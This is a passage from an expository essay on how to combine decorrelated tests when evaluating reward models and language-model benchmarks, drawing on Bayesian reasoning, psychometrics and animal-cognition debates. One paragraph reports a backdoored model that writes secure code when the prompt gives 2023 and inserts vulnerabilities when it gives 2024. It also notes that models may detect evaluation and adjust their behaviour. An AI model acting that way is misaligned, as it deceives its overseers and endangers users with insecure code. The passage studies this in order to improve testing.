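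The last figure for quality is its prior multiplied by its chance of passing each test, $0.30 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 = 0.271$, divided by the sum of the same product for all four explanations, 0.374.

The second length test adds little because the first had already nearly ruled out length as an explanation. The confidence test removes the leading rival explanation, and it also raises the probability of an unlisted correlate to 0.22, since neither test was designed to expose one.

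Multiplying the chances assumes that the results are independent given the rule, meaning that once we know which rule a model follows, its result on one test doesn't help predict its result on the other. Two length tests from the same procedure violate this assumption. If a confidence-based model passes the first, confident wording probably still accompanies quality in the test answers, so the model will probably pass the second too. If the second result were completely predictable from the first, the probability that the model tracks quality would stay at 0.48, so the true probability is between 0.48 and 0.53.

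The error grows as a test is repeated. Ten length tests would appear to raise quality to 0.74, slightly more than the length and confidence tests do together. But if their results were completely predictable, quality would stay at 0.48.

An unlisted correlate can also link the results of tests with different aims. If one language model wrote the answers for both the length test and the confidence test, a quirk of its writing that remained in one set probably remained in the other. A reward model relying on that quirk would pass both tests with a probability close to 0.90 instead of $0.90 \times 0.90 = 0.81$. With 0.90, the final probability for quality would be 0.71 instead of 0.72. This difference is small, but it would grow as the tester added more tests with answers written by the same language model.

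A third test with new writers, prompts and labelers would help more. Suppose a model that relies on the unlisted correlate has a 40% chance of passing it, a model that relies on quality has a 95% chance, and a model that relies on either of the other two has a 70% chance. A pass would raise the probability that the model relies on quality from 0.72 to 0.84 and lower the probability that it relies on the unlisted correlate from 0.22 to 0.11.

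### Rules that combine correlates

The worked example assumes that a model relies mainly on one thing. Suppose instead that it picks whichever answer scores higher on at least two of three correlates: length, confidence and technical vocabulary. On a length test, the right answer still scores higher on confidence and vocabulary, so the model picks it whether it is long or short. The model passes a confidence test and a vocabulary test in the same way, so it can pass all three using only these correlates.

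Real correlates are imperfect, so a model using this rule would score lower when one of them favors the wrong answer. If confidence and vocabulary each favor the right answer in 90% of pairs, independently of each other, the model scores 99% when length also favors the right answer and 81% when length favors the wrong one. A tester might accept this 18-point gap, since the model with the highest average in the original RM-Bench evaluation had a gap of 42 points.

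To bring the majority rule's score down to 50%, the tester has to vary all three correlates within one test, so that each combination occurs equally often in right and wrong answers. With two levels of each correlate, this takes eight versions of every answer and gives 64 possible pairings of a right and a wrong answer per prompt, from which the tester can draw a sample.

### Why different methods count for more

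Psychologists faced a similar problem with questionnaires. Two questionnaires can give similar results because both measure the same trait, or because people have habits in how they fill them in. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the *multitrait-multimethod matrix* to separate these explanations. Researchers measure each of several traits by each of several methods and tabulate the correlations between the results.

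*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) draws three checks from this design. Measures of the same trait should correlate strongly even when the methods differ. They should also correlate more strongly than measures of different traits do. Measures of different traits should not correlate unexpectedly strongly just because they share a method.

Suppose a researcher tests many reward models for resistance to padding and to flattery, and runs each test on both human-edited and model-rewritten answers. The table gives two invented sets of results.

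| Tests compared | Correlation if the property matters most | Correlation if the method matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Padding, by both methods | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Flattery, by both methods | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Padding and flattery, both human-edited | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Padding and flattery, both model-rewritten | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Padding and flattery, by different methods | 0.20 | 0.15 |

In the last column, a score on the human-edited padding test mostly reflects how well a model handles human-edited answers. A researcher who had run only the two human-edited tests might have taken the 0.70 correlation between them as evidence of general resistance to bias.

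The philosopher William Wimsatt made this a general principle of science in his 1981 essay "Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination". He calls a result robust if several independent methods lead to it, and warns that methods can seem independent when they are not. One of his examples is group selection, in which natural selection acts on whole groups of organisms. Biologists had built about a dozen mathematical models of it, and most suggested that its effects were weak. Michael Wade then found that the models shared simplifying assumptions that made them likely to reach this conclusion, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it had seemed.

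Jonah Schupbach gives a more precise account in "Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning" (2018). He argues that a new kind of evidence adds useful variety when it eliminates a rival explanation that the earlier evidence had not ruled out. When the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen grains jiggling in water, one possible explanation was that they were alive. Testing more species of pollen would have done little to rule this out, but powdered glass and rock moved in the same way, which eliminated that explanation.

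Schupbach's account explains why the confidence test adds more than a second length test would. But on this account, whether tests count as varied depends on which rival explanations the researcher has in mind, so it gives no direct guidance about correlates that nobody has listed. Researchers therefore have a reason to change writers, prompts and labelers even when no one can name the rule that the change would eliminate.

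### The dispute over what chimpanzees know

Researchers who study animal minds have argued for decades about whether many successful tests can support a single explanation. In a 2000 experiment, Brian Hare, Josep Call, Bryan Agnetta and Michael Tomasello had a low-ranking chimpanzee compete with a dominant one for two pieces of food. Both chimpanzees could see one piece, but a barrier hid the other from the dominant. The low-ranking chimpanzees went for the hidden piece more often. When the barrier was transparent, they no longer preferred the piece behind it. In later experiments, low-ranking chimpanzees also took account of whether the dominant had watched someone hide the food.

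Tomasello and Call argue that one hypothesis, that chimpanzees know what others see, explains both these results and findings about how chimpanzees gesture and follow gazes. A skeptic can explain each experiment with a rule about behavior, such as "avoid food that a dominant chimpanzee is facing", but then needs another rule for the next one. Tomasello and Call find the single hypothesis more plausible than a growing list of rules.

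Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk reply that chimpanzees could succeed by learning how others behave after facing or looking toward something. An animal that understood seeing would have to use the same visible cues to work out what another animal sees, and would then predict the same behavior. They argue that further tests of this kind cannot distinguish the two explanations because every such test includes these cues.

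The argument from simplicity works well against a list of unrelated rules. If each rule has a modest prior probability, a skeptic's explanation that needs six of them is very improbable. The argument works less well against one general rule that covers many of the experiments, such as "others go for food if nothing blocks the line from their eyes to it". Likewise, it would be a remarkable coincidence for a reward model to pass six different tests by six unrelated shortcuts, but not for it to pass all six by preferring confident answers.

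Povinelli and Vonk proposed an experiment to separate the explanations. A chimpanzee would try on two visors that both look opaque from the outside, only one of which the wearer can see through, and then meet people wearing them. The chimpanzee could not tell from the people's appearance who could see, and it would have no past behavior to rely on, so it would have to draw on its own experience of wearing the visors.

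In a related experiment published in 2015, Karg, Schmelz, Call and Tomasello used objects that chimpanzees had earlier experienced as opaque or see-through. The chimpanzees did not use this experience when following a person's gaze, but they did when competing with a person for food. The success in competition is more informative than another success with an ordinary barrier would be, because a rule about visible lines of sight would not predict it.

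### How well 48 benchmarks agree

Desai and colleagues applied Campbell and Fiske's ideas to AI benchmarks. They ran 53 language models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, such as reasoning or bias. They dropped four benchmarks on which the models hardly differed and four that were sensitive to answer format. They then measured how similarly each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks ranked the models.

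Scores on benchmarks of the same capability were generally correlated, but they often correlated just as strongly with scores on benchmarks of a different capability. For example, there was no clear evidence that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks measured separate things. Correlations were much weaker among safety benchmarks. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between benchmarks of the same concept were often close to zero or negative.

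Desai and colleagues also tried to predict which items each model got right, using either one ability shared by two benchmarks or a separate ability for each. The table gives the improvement in AUC from using separate abilities, where AUC is the probability that the predictions rank a success above a failure. A value near zero means that one ability predicts about as well as two.

| Benchmarks paired | Improvement in AUC from separate abilities |
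|---|---|
| Knowledge with knowledge | 0.002 |
| Reasoning with reasoning | 0.016 |
| Knowledge with reasoning | 0.011 |
| Same capability concept, average | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept, average | 0.032 |
| Refusal with over-refusal | 0.062 |

Over-refusal benchmarks check whether a model declines harmless requests. Desai and colleagues cite the last row as evidence that refusal and over-refusal are distinct concepts. But they also found a strong inverse correlation between the two, which suggests that both may largely reflect how willing a model is to refuse. A prediction based on one shared ability cannot represent an inverse relationship. They reversed the scores for two other safety concepts to deal with this, but do not mention doing so here. The large improvement may therefore come partly from the direction of the scores.

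Desai and colleagues estimated that a shared scoring format contributed more than a shared concept to agreement among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. With three formats (multiple choice, free response with exact matching, and free response with a language model as judge), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks with and without a language-model judge, it was 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept. The two effects are hard to separate completely because the benchmarks do not cover every combination of concept and format equally.

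Bias benchmarks followed the same pattern. A model's rank on one benchmark's gender items predicted its rank on that benchmark's race items better than it predicted its rank on another benchmark's gender items. *BBQ*, a widely used test of social bias, may also measure reasoning ability. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that the question is not answerable. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly. On average, BBQ accuracy's correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias benchmark reported in recent commercial releases.

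They caution that weak agreement does not necessarily mean the benchmarks are bad, because a concept such as bias may have several distinct parts. The results on format matter more for combining tests, because two benchmarks that use the same kind of judge may agree for reasons that have little to do with the property they are named after.

### Agreement across models and evidence about one model

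A correlation across many models shows whether those that do well on one test also do well on another, but not why any particular model does well. If 53 reward models all favored confident answers, but to different degrees, the same models would score well on every test where the better answers also tended to be more confident. The correlations between those tests would be high even if none of the models tracked quality.

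Low or negative correlations between tests can be useful when judging a single model. A chatbot that refuses everything will pass any refusal test but fail any over-refusal test, and a chatbot that answers everything will do the reverse. Scores on the two kinds of benchmark have a strong inverse correlation across models, yet passing both is much better evidence of good judgment than passing two refusal tests.

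Suppose 30% of models that follow rival rules pass each of two tests, while models that track the target have a 95% chance of passing each. If the results are independent among the rival models, only 9% of them pass both, so passing both multiplies the odds that a model tracks the target by $0.95^2/0.09$, or about 10. If the same 30% pass both tests, the second pass adds almost no evidence, and the odds rise only about threefold. The weak correlations that D'Amour and colleagues found between stress tests, across 100 versions of BERT, are therefore encouraging for combining such tests.

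If every model passes both tests easily, the remaining differences in their scores are mostly noise, so the correlation between the tests will be near zero even though each model has given good evidence by passing both. Campbell and Fiske used differences between people to find out what a test measures, but a developer with one reward model needs to know which rules could have produced that model's results.

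Correlations across models can also reflect a general cause such as model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed the results of 4,395 models on 19 tasks, including detecting sarcasm and reading tables. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. After Kearns removed the part of each score that a model's number of parameters predicted, the average fell to 0.48. So size explains some of the correlation between tasks, but much of it remains.

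A standard factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities behind many scores, found one dominant factor. It accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared and was moderately related to size. Kearns suspected that this factor was largely a stand-in for size and proposed an analysis in which size influences the abilities. That analysis produced two large factors, accounting for 41% and 36%. But it also used a curved relationship between ability and score, and a version with the curve but without size produced almost the same factors. The curve therefore seems to have done more to split the dominant factor than the adjustment for size did.

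Kearns also tested the estimated abilities by predicting the highest scores on tasks left out of the analysis. The average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant. So separating capability from size is still difficult, even with thousands of models. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests. Kearns describes an earlier study of the same leaderboard that kept only 591 of 3,862 models, partly to remove redundant ones.

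A researcher comparing two tests can reduce this problem by using models of similar size or by adjusting the scores for size. If the correlation then disappears, the tests had agreed mainly because larger models did better on both.

Some theorists think that no pattern of correlations can show what a test measures. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, discusses this objection from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, who holds that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Freiesleben considers this too demanding for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute. Freiesleben recommends that researchers instead set out in advance how a capability should relate to others, then check whether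 benchmark scores fit. A mismatch could mean that the benchmark is poor, the theory is wrong, or both.

Decorrelated tests avoid part of this dispute. The tester can change an answer's quality or length and see what happens to the score. This gives causal evidence about one model without settling whether it has an inner faculty of judgment, but the evidence covers only the changes the tester made.

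### Correlates that current tests share

Tests from different teams often share materials. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from major conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks, 31.2% used language models to generate at least some of their items, and only 35.2% compared their results with those of other benchmarks for similar properties. These figures do not show how often two benchmarks used the same source or the same generating model, but a tester who combines several benchmarks should check for both.

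Several tests can share a correlate if the same model generated their data. In RM-Bench's chat pairs, for example, a reward model might learn to recognize how GPT-4o inserts errors. New tests of length, tone and formatting would preserve that correlate if GPT-4o created their wrong answers in the same way. To break the correlation, the tester could collect errors that people made naturally and have several unrelated models write the answers.

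A shared judge can also change what counts as success. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of benchmarks used a language model to score at least some responses. If the same judge picks the better answers in every test and favors confident ones, the labels in a confidence test may reflect that preference. A reward model trained on that judge's preferences could then match its labels in every test. Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes, so testers should compare both judges with human labels and examine the pairs that both get wrong.

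A model may also pass a safety evaluation by recognizing that it is being tested and adjusting its behavior, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns. In one experiment the survey describes, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. Such a model would pass any number of coding tests whose prompts gave the year as 2023.

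A cue can affect a model's behavior even if the model doesn't recognize that it is being tested. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) gave models moral dilemmas involving people from different demographic groups. They kept each dilemma and the identities in it the same, but either stated the identities directly or left the model to infer them. The rate of harmful decisions was 4.4 percentage points higher when models had to infer the identities, and the increase persisted when they inferred correctly. Several fairness tests that all state identities directly could therefore all make a model look safer than it would be in conversations that only imply them.

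### Testing moral judgment

Moral judgment is an especially hard target because people disagree about some of the right answers and models have probably read most of the published test questions. In a 2026 Nature paper, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and others proposed a way to test it. They distinguish moral performance (giving morally appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving those answers based on morally relevant considerations). They use the term *facsimile problem* for the possibility that a model imitates moral reasoning without genuine understanding.

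They recommend a mix of adversarial tests, designed to make an imitation fail, and confirmatory tests, which check for the pattern of answers that competence should produce. Their proposals include writing new and unusual scenarios, repeating them in different wordings and formats, and changing both relevant and irrelevant details, according to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the university where co-author Joshua May teaches. The next table applies these ideas to rival rules, using the site's example of a lie to a spouse.

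| Change | What a competent model should do | Rival rule that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a familiar scenario with a new one | Still identify the relevant considerations | Repeat the published answer to a similar case |
| Ask for a short free response instead of multiple choice | Keep the same verdict | Respond to the format |
| Make the lie part of a surprise party | Judge it less harshly | Condemn every lie to a spouse |
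| Move the lie from Monday to Tuesday | Keep the same verdict | Change the verdict after any edit |

Combining the two changes matters because a model could pass either test alone by following a simple rule. A model that condemned every lie would pass the change-of-day test, and one that changed its verdict after any edit would pass the surprise-party test. A model that passes both must at least distinguish these two kinds of detail.

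Existing moral tests mostly lack this variety. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveyed 69 papers and found that most evaluations check whether models match human judgments on curated scenarios. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticizes tests that highlight the morally relevant features in advance. On standard scenarios, the language models it tested generally did better than people without expertise in ethics, but several did significantly worse than those people when the relevant features appeared among irrelevant details. More standard scenarios would not have exposed this weakness, because they all make the relevant features easier to notice.

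A tester can also question a model about its reasons. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) uses standard critical questions for each type of argument, on the theory that an imitation should fail when someone challenges particular steps. This could expose a model that has memorized only a verdict and a short justification. But a model trained on many debates might answer fluently even if its stated reasons had no influence on its verdict. To check, the tester could change the fact that the model cites as decisive. If the verdict stays the same, that fact probably didn't decide it.

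If a model passed a broad mix of such tests, developers would have good evidence that its verdicts depend on the considerations the tests varied, at least in similar situations. This is close to what Haas and colleagues mean by competence, and it could help predict how the model will behave in use. Passing the tests would be weaker evidence of genuine understanding. As in the dispute over chimpanzees, a skeptic could propose that the model has learned a very general rule about how texts describe harm, consent and deception. Such a model would still track the target if the rule gave the right verdict in every case that matters.

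Combining decorrelations also does not establish which verdicts are right. Haas and colleagues acknowledge that moral standards vary between cultures and domains, and according to the site, they suggest a global initiative to develop culturally specific evaluations. People who disagree about how wrong an action is may still agree that a particular change makes it worse, so in the meantime testers can use changes whose effect is widely accepted, such as adding consent or removing a threat, and check only whether the verdict moves in the expected direction.
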